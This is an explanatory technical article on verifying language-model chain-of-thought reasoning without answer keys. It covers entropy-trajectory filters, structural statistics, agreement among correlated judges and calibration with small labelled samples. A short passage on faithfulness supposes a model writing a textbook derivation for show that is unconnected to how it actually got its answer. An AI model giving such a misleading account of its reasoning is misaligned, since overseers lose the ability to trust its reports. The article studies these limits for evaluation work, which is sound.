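# Checking chain-of-thought reasoning without an answer key, and the limits of step-order statistics

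## What there is to check in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting, the technique of asking for one, dates from 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions into the prompt. The model copied their step-by-step form and did better on multi-step problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed the same year that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce a chain without worked solutions. Developers have since trained models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains without such an instruction.

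A written chain of thought is harder to check than it looks because, as Cochran (2026) points out in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, an incorrect chain reads as fluently as a correct one. A reader who has the correct answer can at least compare the chain against it, but without that answer the reader has only the question and the chain.

A chain of thought can contain very little to check. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) studied the computation inside a model. They asked a modified copy of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model wrote 5 + 9 = 14, then 7 × 14 = 98, then 98 + 7 = 105, and answered 105. The correct chain is 5 + 9 = 14, then 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147.

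All three equations in the wrong chain are true, and every number they use is either given in the problem or the result of an earlier step. The mistake is the step 7 × 14 = 98, because the outer parentheses require adding 7 to 14 before multiplying. The whole chain would be a correct solution to 7 × (5 + 9) + 7, so someone who read the three lines without the question would find no error.

### Four properties that come apart

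People who call a chain of thought "good" may mean any of four things. The final answer may be correct. The steps may be valid, meaning each follows from the problem and the steps before it. The chain may be coherent, meaning its steps read as connected and come in a sensible order. Or it may be faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not that computation was right.

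The 105 chain is coherent, but its answer is wrong and its second step is invalid. It also seems faithful. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed a single internal feature associated with multiplication, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 as its second step and reached 147, which suggests that the written error reflected an error in the computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a chain may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

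A correct answer can also follow from an invalid chain. Suppose the model had written 5 + 9 = 14, then 14 + 7 = 23, then 7 × 23 = 147. The two arithmetic errors cancel, so anyone who marks only the last line gives full credit. This happens in practice. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a rate of 51.8% for invalid chains with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The figure comes from *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark that asks a model to find the earliest error in a solution. The survey gives shortcut reasoning as one possible explanation, where the model guesses the answer directly from the question without using the chain.

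A valid inference can reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false fact. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain which states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so the paper's annotators would mark that step as logically correct. They check the facts separately, against Wikipedia. Arithmetic problems that state all the numbers needed mostly avoid this complication, which is one reason researchers like them.

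Once a chain contains an error, it is unclear whether later steps can count as valid. For example, the step 98 + 7 = 105 may follow from the line above it, even though that line should not be there. Jacovi and colleagues leave the correctness of a logical step undefined once an earlier logical step has failed. *ProcessBench* avoids the problem because its task is only to find the earliest error. Any count of valid steps after the first error therefore depends on a convention.

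Shuffling the steps is the easiest way to separate coherence from validity. Written backwards, the correct chain is 7 × 21 = 147, then 14 + 7 = 21, then 5 + 9 = 14. A careful reader could still deduce each line from the expression, but the first line uses 21 before any step has produced it. Lee and Hockenmaier describe random shuffling as an intuitive way to make an incoherent chain, and note that much earlier work treats coherence as a kind of validity. They also call coherence the more subjective judgement, since annotators of different datasets disagree about whether a trivial step needs stating.

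Faithfulness is different again, because nothing in the text of a chain settles it. A model could recall 147 from its training data and then write out the textbook derivation for show, giving a correct, valid and coherent chain with no connection to how the answer came about. Nwadike and colleagues propose a simple test: change a step that ought to matter and see whether the final answer changes in the way it should. If the answer stays put under many such changes, the chain is weak evidence about the computation. (The word itself causes trouble. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, most authors use "faithfulness" for logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is much closer to validity.)

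### What "without ground truth" can mean

Ground truth is an independent record of what is correct. It can be answer labels, which give the right final answer to each problem, or step labels, which mark each step as right or wrong. Step labels are scarcer and less reliable. Jacovi and colleagues collected five annotations for each chain but set aside 18% of the chains because at least one step had no label that at least three annotators agreed on.

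A method that works "without ground truth" may lack labels at any of three points, and the phrase hides large differences between them.

Checking "without an answer key" often means only that nobody has the correct answer when the method is used. A method can meet that requirement even if its designers trained it on any number of labelled chains. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on chains that GPT-5 Mini had marked as right or wrong. Once trained, the network needs no label for a new chain.

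A stricter requirement is to use no labels in building the method either, whether to fit a model or to set a threshold. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) meets this requirement for a group of verifiers, which are models or programs that judge whether steps or answers are correct. It combines their scores without labelled data, but it relies on assumptions, for example that more than half of the verifiers do better than chance. Many methods come close to the requirement by using only a small labelled set. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) uses about 1,000 expert-labelled steps to correct how a cheap model grades.

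On the strictest reading of "without an answer key", there are no labels even for testing whether the method works. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, argues that only logical consistency can then be checked. Two experts who disagree on a test cannot both have a perfect score. If they agree on every item, either could have any score, and they may share every mistake.

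Researchers who develop label-free methods still use labels to evaluate them. Lee and colleagues tested their label-free combination on benchmarks with known answers, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. *STEP* (2026) describes a method that needs no training and reports its success as AUROC, which requires labels to compute. These researchers probably have no alternative, but a user without an answer key has to assume that their results carry over.

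A rule for accepting chains sometimes works less well on a new set of problems. Cochran applied one label-free rule to chains from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two sets of problems, and scored the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the rule accepted 56.3% of the chains, and 88.8% of those led to the right answer. On the harder MATH-500, it accepted 14.6%, and 74.0% of those led to the right answer. A user without an answer key would have noticed the drop in acceptances but not the drop in accuracy.

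### Statistics computed from the order of the steps

Cochran's rule is an example of a filter, which accepts or rejects a chain by comparing a number with a threshold. The number here can be called an ordering statistic. It depends on the order of the steps, their types, the links between them or the uncertainty after each one, and it can be computed without judging whether any step logically follows.

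Such statistics come in three families. The first tracks how the model's uncertainty about the final answer changes from step to step. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026, a different Zhao from the one behind the arithmetic example) samples five short completions after each step and measures how much their answers differ. The second family tags each step by its function, such as planning, calculating or checking, and records which kinds follow which. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses eight such tags. The third represents the chain as a reasoning graph, with steps as nodes and arrows showing which step uses which, and measures the graph's shape. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) computes the fraction of steps that lie in abandoned branches.

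The arithmetic example is a hard case for all of these measures. The 105 and 147 chains each consist of three calculations, with every step feeding the next and no branch abandoned, so they have the same sequence of step types and the same graph. Only a measure of uncertainty could separate them, and only if the model happened to be less confident on the wrong path. If it misread the parentheses with high confidence, its confidence in 105 would grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, under their own measure, a chain may end in a wrong answer with every step labelled "successful", even when the model that labelled the steps can identify the answer as wrong.

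An ordering statistic can still be useful on average. Many wrong chains do wander, backtrack or waver, and a statistic that picks those out may be worth having if it takes little compute, which is its main attraction. The usual label-free alternative is self-consistency, in which the model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. With forty chains, this takes about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, against roughly 1,500 for Zhao's measure. Zhao's measure therefore uses about five times as many tokens as a single chain, but an eighth as many as forty. It also needs no human grader and no access to the inside of the model. Cochran warns that people tend to start using a diagnostic that takes so little compute before anyone has checked it independently.

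The saving is less clear in the other two families, which require tagging the steps or drawing the graph. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to tag sentences. Banfi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge every pair of steps, or 1,225 pairs for a chain of 50 steps.

All three families also depend on where one step ends and the next begins, and studies divide chains differently. Zhao looks for markers like "Step 1:" and, if there are none, uses sentences or line breaks. Li and colleagues count every sentence. Banfi and colleagues split at words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merge fragments shorter than 100 characters. Cochran split at blank lines and later found that chains from Mistral-7B, another small open model, had a median of 2 steps when split this way and 8 when split at every line break. The claim that uncertainty fell at every step is much weaker for 2 steps than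 for 8.

### Counting what a filter lets through

Zhao's pilot experiment is small enough to work through by hand. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one chain for each of 300 GSM8K problems. A filter accepted a chain if the model's uncertainty about the final answer never rose by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next. Zhao then compared the final answers with the answer key.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
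|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 152 | 69 | 221 |
| Rejected | 37 | 42 | 79 |
| Total | 189 | 111 | 300 |

(The paper's text gives 42 as the number of correct chains among the rejected. Its own accuracy and recall figures imply 37 correct and 42 wrong, as in the table.)

Coverage is the share of chains that the filter accepts, here 221 of 300, or 73.7%. Accuracy is 68.8% among the accepted chains and 63.0% among all 300, so discarding about a quarter of the chains raises accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

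The filter accepted 69 wrong chains, which are called false acceptances here. They make up 31% of the accepted chains, which is the figure Zhao reports, but the filter missed 62% of all the wrong chains. Zhao calls these cases false positives, whereas Zhao and colleagues treat "incorrect" as the positive class, which makes a missed error a false negative.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 50%. The table allows 189 × 111 = 20,979 pairings of a right chain with a wrong one. The filter accepted the right chain and rejected the wrong one in 6,384 of them, did the reverse in 2,553, and accepted both or rejected both in the remaining 12,042. Counting half of these ties gives an AUROC of 59%, slightly above chance. As Cochran notes, the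 comparison is a little unfair to a yes-or-no filter, because such a filter, unlike a score that takes many values, cannot rank chains within the accepted or rejected group, and more than half of the pairs here are ties.

Plain accuracy can mislead far more than this when errors are rare. Experts judged 91.6% of the steps in Murugaboopathy and colleagues' test set to be sound. A filter that accepts every step would therefore be 91.6% accurate, but it would catch no errors and have an AUROC of 50%.

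The table also counts right answers rather than valid chains. Some of the 152 successes may have reached the right number through faulty reasoning, and because Zhao had no step labels, we can't tell how many. A method that predicts whether an answer is right may not be able to find bad steps. Banfi and colleagues trained a network on the shape of the reasoning graph, and it predicts with modest accuracy whether the final answer is right. When they trained a similar network to find individual hallucinated steps, the same graphs carried almost no signal.

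## What theory allows without labels

### Chains with the same structure

Any statistic that depends only on the order of the steps and the links between them must give the same score to two chains with the same structure, such as the 105 chain and the 147 chain. A filter based on such a statistic therefore accepts both chains or rejects both, whatever its threshold.

Suppose 90% of the chains with one structure are valid, but only 40% of those with another. A filter that keeps the first kind and discards the second will raise the share of valid chains. It will also keep the invalid 10% of the first kind, and no formula based only on structure can separate them from the valid chains, because their structure is the same. These percentages are also specific to one model and one set of problems. Somebody has to grade chains to learn the percentages, which may be different for the next set of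 problems.

All this assumes that the statistic ignores content, but finer tags can include some. If the tags record each step's operation, the wrong chain becomes add, multiply, add and the right one becomes add, add, multiply, so a statistic can distinguish them. Identifying the right one still requires the question, since add, multiply, add is the correct order for 7 × (5 + 9) + 7. A chain with an arithmetic error, such as 5 + 9 = 14, 14 + 7 = 23, 7 × 23 = 161, has the same tags as the correct chain. To catch that error, a program has to do the addition, which is checking an inference rather than computing an ordering statistic.

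A reasoning graph can also reflect the content of the steps, because drawing it requires processing their text. A model that decides which steps depend on which may leave out an arrow where an inference looks wrong. If a statistic computed from that graph predicts errors, it may do so because of the model's judgement of the steps rather than the graph's shape.

### Confidence in a wrong step

This argument doesn't apply to statistics based on the model's uncertainty, but they have a similar limitation. Zhao's measure is the entropy of the sampled answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the five completions that give a particular answer. It depends only on these shares, not on what the answers are.

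Suppose that after 5 + 9 = 14, three completions end in 105 and two in 147, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. After 7 × 14 = 98, four of the five end in 105, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. After the last step, all five end in 105, and the entropy is zero. Swapping 105 and 147 throughout would leave all three entropies unchanged. A model that gives a wrong step high probability therefore produces a falling curve that the filter accepts, and 69 wrong chains with such a curve passed in Zhao's pilot.

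So the curve measures confidence, and inferring truth from confidence requires a further premise. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (He, Liu and Sanchez, 2026) states its premise explicitly. Its method samples K chains for a question and computes the entropy of the final answers, divided by log K so that it runs from 0 to 1. It keeps a chain only if this entropy is at most a threshold δ. The paper proves that the most common answer must then have a share of at least K^(−δ). With ten samples and a threshold of 0.2, that minimum share is 63%.

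The proof concerns only agreement, and the paper acknowledges that a model can consistently produce the same wrong answer. It therefore also assumes that the majority answer never becomes less likely to be correct as entropy falls. Under that assumption, keeping only low-entropy chains cannot reduce the expected share of correct answers.

The assumption is plausible, but it guarantees little. It concerns averages over questions, so it allows any number of confident errors. It also requires only that accuracy be higher when answers agree, so a model that is right 10% of the time when its answers scatter and 20% of the time when they agree would satisfy it. Using labels, Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement among 50 sampled answers was associated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. Yet when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers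 to a graduate-level science question coincided, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### What agreement between judges reveals

The verdicts of two verifiers cannot, on their own, show whether the pair is accurate. Suppose each verifier says yes or no to whether a step is valid. Each is right 80% of the time, on valid and invalid steps alike, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of steps and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If each were right only 20% of the time, they would both be right on 4% and both wrong on 64%, so they would still agree on 68%.

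Unequal accuracies make things worse. If the accuracies are a and b, the agreement rate is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1.

When two verifiers agree 68% of the time, the product is 0.36. Both could be 80% accurate, or one could be 90% accurate and the other 72.5%, or one could be perfect and the other 68% accurate.

A third judge narrows the accuracies to two possible sets. Three judges yield three such products, one for each pair. Multiplying the two products that involve the first judge, dividing by the third product and taking the square root gives that judge's 2a − 1, up to sign. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of steps, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the first judge's value is plus or minus 0.8. The three accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or else 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The two sets can't be told apart from the verdicts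 alone, so choosing the first requires assuming that most judges beat chance.

The problem is much older than language models. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers patient records, where nobody has the true responses to check observers against. It uses expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess at the true responses, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. The algorithm can converge to a solution that is only locally optimal.

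*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) covers yes/no judges whose accuracy may differ between items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no. If the judges' errors are independent, the covariances between their verdicts rank them by the average of those two accuracies, but leave open whether the order is reversed. The better-than-chance assumption, which *FUSE* also makes, settles the order. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) gives an exact version for three independent yes/no classifiers, whose votes narrow their accuracies to two possible sets, one of which is correct.

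With more than two options, the mirror solution disappears. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, prove that three judges' answers then determine their accuracies, even if every judge does worse than chance, provided that none is exactly at chance. With four options, for example, any two judges agree on a third of the questions whether the judges are always wrong or right half the time. The two cases differ in how often all three judges agree, which is 11.1% of questions if they are always wrong and 13.9% if they are right half the time. The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. It doesn't help with judging whether a step follows, because that question usually has only two answers, yes or no.

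### When judges make the same mistakes

Everything so far has assumed that the judges err independently. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always err together, their majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one judge. They also agree on every step, so the formula above would give an accuracy of 100%.

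Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the share of cases where both are wrong rises from 4% to 8%. Their agreement rises to 76%, and someone who assumed independence would infer that each judge is 86% accurate. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) shows that this bias persists even with unlimited data, and that it makes judges who share errors seem more accurate than they are and an independent judge alongside them seem less accurate.

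Gorbett and colleagues show that, in general, the verdicts alone are not enough to estimate the correlation and correct for it. They give two judges a pair of complementary claims, exactly one of which is true. Suppose both judges accept the same claim and reject the other. They are both right if the accepted claim is true and both wrong if it is false. Switching which claim is labeled true turns one case into the other without changing any verdict, just as exchanging 105 and 147 left the entropies unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for judges who give numerical scores. An error they all share does not show up in their disagreement, so finding it requires an outside anchor or further assumptions.

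Contradictory claims are the exception, because a judge that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. The rate at which two judges both accept both claims is therefore a lower bound on their shared error rate, and measuring it requires no labels. In the running example, the claims could be that the expression exceeds 120 and that it does not. A judge that consistently misreads the parentheses accepts only the second claim, so this check misses its error.

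Gorbett and colleagues tried this on 15 open-weight models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, which judged short claims without writing any reasoning. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted on three datasets were false. Contradictions were enough to prove only 2–11% false.

The measured errors of real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from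 different companies and had different architectures.

Models can share wrong answers even more often on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Rozza and colleagues' proof also requires wrong answers to be spread evenly, and errors that cluster like this violate that condition.

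*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges with mean error correlation φ, that number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Kohli had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and scored them on 1,000 items against the majority of 100 human annotators. Their mean error correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes, and adding judges at that correlation could not raise the number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

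Pairwise correlations may even understate how often models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, graded the final answers of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Chen proves that no such fit can be relied on, because sets of three or more models can have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations but all fail together at different rates.

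The usual precaution is to choose judges from different model families, but this seems to help little. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with simple classifiers that judge claims from a model's internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

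These studies scored answers and labels, and none had models check the steps of a chain. Step-checking probably has the same problem, since a model that misreads nested parentheses when solving a problem may well misread them when checking one.

### Right answers and valid reasoning

Even a reliable estimate of how often the answer is right would leave the reasoning unexamined. He and colleagues write the probability that a chain is fully correct as a product:

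P(answer right and reasoning valid) = P(answer right) × P(reasoning valid, given answer right).

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it needs no assumption. Agreement between sampled answers gives evidence mainly about the first factor, because the comparison uses only the last line of each chain. In a pilot on 90 GSM8K questions, the filter from He et al. accepted 81 chains, 74 of which had the right answer. He et al. did not measure the second factor. When several chains reach the majority answer, their method keeps the shortest one without checking its steps.

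The second factor can be small. *ProcessBench* found invalid chains in 51.8% of the solutions with right answers. At that rate, a filter that accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one would still accept more invalid chains than valid ones.

The product can also be split in the other order, into P(reasoning valid) × P(answer right, given reasoning valid). For an arithmetic problem that includes all the facts needed to solve it, a complete chain of valid steps must end in the right answer, so the second factor is 1. Confirming that every step is valid would therefore also confirm the answer, but a right answer doesn't confirm the steps, because invalid steps can still lead to it.

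### Information gained at each step

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) proposes scoring steps without step labels. Its premise is that a correct step should make the correct answer easier to predict. If Y is the correct answer and X_j is the state of the chain after step j, the information gain of step j is the conditional mutual information I(Y; X_j | X_{j−1}). This is the information the step adds about Y beyond what the previous state supplied.

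To estimate it, they fine-tune a second language model, the supervisor, to predict Y from partial chains. In a single chain, the gain from step j is log p(Y | X_j) − log p(Y | X_{j−1}). Suppose the supervisor gives 147 a probability of 0.3 after 5 + 9 = 14. If the next step is 14 + 7 = 21 and the probability rises to 0.6, the gain is 0.69. If the next step is instead 7 × 14 = 98 and the probability falls to 0.1, the gain is −1.10.

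A theorem supports the method under two assumptions. The first is that the model can carry out only operations that it could compose from those in its training data. The second is that once a chain needs an operation outside that set, the rest of the path carries no information about the correct path beyond what the last good state contained. Every step from that point on then has zero gain.

A step that gains nothing may be redundant rather than wrong. On PRM800K, a collection of model-written mathematics solutions with human labels for each step, correct steps had a mean gain of 0.168 and wrong steps 0.058. Steps that annotators marked neutral had the lowest mean gain, −0.011.

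The estimates also differ from the definition. An arithmetic question already determines its answer, so in strict information-theoretic terms no step, right or wrong, can add anything to a state that includes the question. The estimates are positive because the supervisor is a limited predictor. They measure how much easier a step makes the supervisor's prediction, which is reasonable to measure but depends on the choice of supervisor.

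The method still needs correct final answers as labels. Ton and colleagues use them to train the supervisor, and they need the correct answer, Y, again in the formula that scores a new chain. To find out which kind of operation a model gets wrong, they must also sort the steps by sub-task. Someone with no answer key cannot compute the gain, because the formula includes Y. Replacing Y with the model's own majority answer would make the formula computable, but it would then measure how far each step moves the supervisor towards that answer, and a confident error would score well again.

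When answers are available, the method can locate errors that other answer-based methods fail to locate. Ton and colleagues had Llama-3-8B compute 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for random integers below 100,000, and the model got 80%, 98% and 42% of these right. The average gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so the gain was lowest at the third step, where the model made the most errors. Another method trains a classifier to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. Its prediction averaged 0.24 at all three steps, apparently because the model's failures depended on x and y, so the classifier could predict them from the question.

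Results for single steps are weaker than these averages. On an equal mix of correct and incorrect PRM800K steps, a threshold on the gain flagged 84% of the incorrect steps but also 37% of the correct ones.

### What a small labelled sample buys

A few human labels can keep a success-rate estimate accurate when automatic judges make dependent errors, which adding more judges cannot do. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of estimating a success rate from three automatic judges. As the judges' errors became more dependent on one another, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343. The average error stayed below 0.01 for an estimate that also used human labels for a random 10% of cases.

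Labels can also guarantee a limit on how often wrong chains pass a filter. The standard technique, conformal calibration, sets the threshold from the ranking of labelled examples. For example, if graders have found 99 chains to be wrong, each can be scored with any statistic and the threshold set at the fifth-highest score. A new wrong chain from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most 5%. In general, setting the threshold at the k-th highest score among n wrong chains limits this chance to k/(n + 1).

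The guarantee limits the share of wrong chains that are accepted to 5%, however poor the statistic is, but a poor statistic lowers coverage. If every structure is as common among wrong chains as among right ones, a structural score will accept only about 5% of the right chains too. In Zhao's sample, where 37% of the chains had wrong answers, 37% of the accepted chains would then also be wrong. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of accepted chains that are wrong, which is usually what a user wants to know.

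Grading a random sample of accepted chains bounds that second share directly. If graders find that all 100 chains in a sample are valid, the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the accepted chains are invalid. Chen used the same method to estimate a failure rate of 3.0–8.1% from 17 failures in 330.

Both guarantees rest on an assumption about sampling. Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled wrong chains and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Clopper–Pearson assumes that the graded chains are independent random draws from the chains that the filter accepts in use. Harder problems, a different model or a new prompt can break either assumption, as the move from GSM8K to MATH-500 did for Cochran's filter. Answer labels give a bound only on wrong answers,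 so a bound on invalid reasoning requires graders who have read the steps.

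## Studies of uncertainty and agreement along the chain

A model may be confident more often when its answer is right than when it is wrong, though confidence doesn't guarantee a right answer. Measuring how much more often requires experiments with answer labels. Zhao ran such an experiment on the entropy of a model's answers, and Cochran repeated it on four models. Other researchers have measured agreement between several complete chains, or between a chain and a partial rewrite of it.

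### Measuring an entropy trajectory

In Zhao's procedure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first writes one chain of at most 512 tokens at a sampling temperature of 0.1, which keeps the model close to its most likely wording. A program splits the chain into steps, 4.9 on average. After each step, the model gets the question and the chain so far and writes five continuations of at most 150 tokens each, at a temperature of 0.7 so that they can differ. The program takes the final number in each continuation as its answer and computes the entropy of the five answers in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

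Suppose that after the first step two continuations end in 147, two in 105 and one in 161. The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.05 nats. If the answers split three to two after the second step, the entropy is 0.67. If all five agree after the last step, it is zero. The filter rejects a chain if the entropy rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next, so it accepts this one. It would reject the chain if the first two values were swapped, even though the final answers would still be unanimous.

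If a model consistently misreads 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), all five continuations may end in 105 after every step. The entropies are then 0, 0 and 0, and the filter accepts the wrong chain. In a chain that handles the parentheses correctly, four of the five continuations might reach the right answer, 147, after the first step, three after the second and all five after the third, with the rest ending in 105. The entropies are then 0.50, 0.67 and 0, and the filter rejects the chain.

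With only five samples, entropy can also rise by chance. If a model always has an 80% chance of giving one answer and a 20% chance of giving another, a second set of five continuations will have higher entropy than the first about a third of the time. The tolerance of 0.01 nats doesn't prevent this because it is too small to change any verdict. Cochran found that the entropy of five answers took only 13 distinct values in practice, no two of them closer than 0.015 nats.

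### How well falling entropy predicted right answers

In Zhao's pilot, accepted chains were right 68.8% of the time and rejected ones 46.8%, a gap of 21.9 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 34.3). Zhao then ran the same model on both full benchmarks. Accepted chains were right 93.2% of the time and rejected ones 81.7% on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, compared with 63.7% and 30.4% on MATH-500. Zhao's counts imply that the filter accepted 61 of the 138 wrong chains on GSM8K and 49 of the 303 on MATH-500. It caught most of the errors on MATH-500, the harder benchmark, but only by rejecting 365 of the 500 chains, including 111 with the right answer.

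The pilot's 21.9-point gap is probably not typical, and the 11.5-point gap from the full GSM8K run is a better guide. The model got 63.0% of the pilot problems right but 89.5% of the full benchmark. A random sample of 300 would rarely differ from the full set by more than four points, so something besides the choice of problems must have been different. When Zhao repeated the 300-problem run with three other random seeds, accuracy was again higher than in the pilot, and the gaps were only 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points.

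Zhao mainly argues that the shape of the entropy curve predicts correctness and the size of the fall does not. In the pilot, the total drop in entropy from first step to last had almost no rank correlation with correctness (−0.06). Wrong chains had a slightly larger mean drop than right ones, 0.68 nats against 0.59. Zhao suggests that some wrong chains converge quickly on a wrong answer. The number of rises in entropy did predict correctness. On MATH-500, accuracy was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

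Some of these differences could reflect how hard the problems are, since a model is likely to be less uncertain on easy ones. To check this, Zhao grouped the pilot problems by how much three separate chains agreed on the answer. Within each group, the gap between accepted and rejected chains was still 18 to 24 points.

The entropy filter looks less efficient when compared with the same three chains than with forty-chain voting. Keeping the 73.7% of problems on which the three chains agree most gives 70.6% correct answers, against 68.8% for the entropy filter at the same coverage. That is a difference of only about four problems, but the three chains use 831 tokens per question and the entropy filter uses about 1,500. Asking the model to rate its own answers takes almost no extra computation but was useless here, because the answers it rated highest were right 62.4% of the time, slightly less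 often than the whole set.

### The preregistered reproduction

Cochran filed the hypotheses, success criteria and analysis plan with an online registry, the Open Science Framework, before starting the main runs, which prevents a researcher from choosing the criteria to suit the results. The study ran four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on all of GSM8K and MATH-500. Three are ordinary instruction-following models, and the fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained to imitate the long chains of DeepSeek-R1.

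| Model and benchmark | Chains accepted | Accuracy gap, accepted minus rejected (points) | Correlation of total drop with correctness | AUROC, pass/fail flag | AUROC, number of rises | AUROC, final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 56.3% | 9.6 | −0.02 | 59.1% | 62.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5, MATH-500 | 14.6% | 27.5 | 0.41 | 56.9% | 69.0% | 77.1% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 69.3% | 20.7 | 0.03 | 58.9% | 59.6% | 61.2% |
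| Mistral, MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.5 | 0.16 | 60.1% | 64.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 51.1% | 21.9 | 0.13 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | 15.7% | 21.9 | 0.37 | 56.8% | 67.5% | 77.4% |
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 1.3% | 48.9 | 0.46 | 51.4% | 56.2% | 81.2% |
| R1-Distill, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 0.38 | 50.2% | 59.9% | 78.6% |

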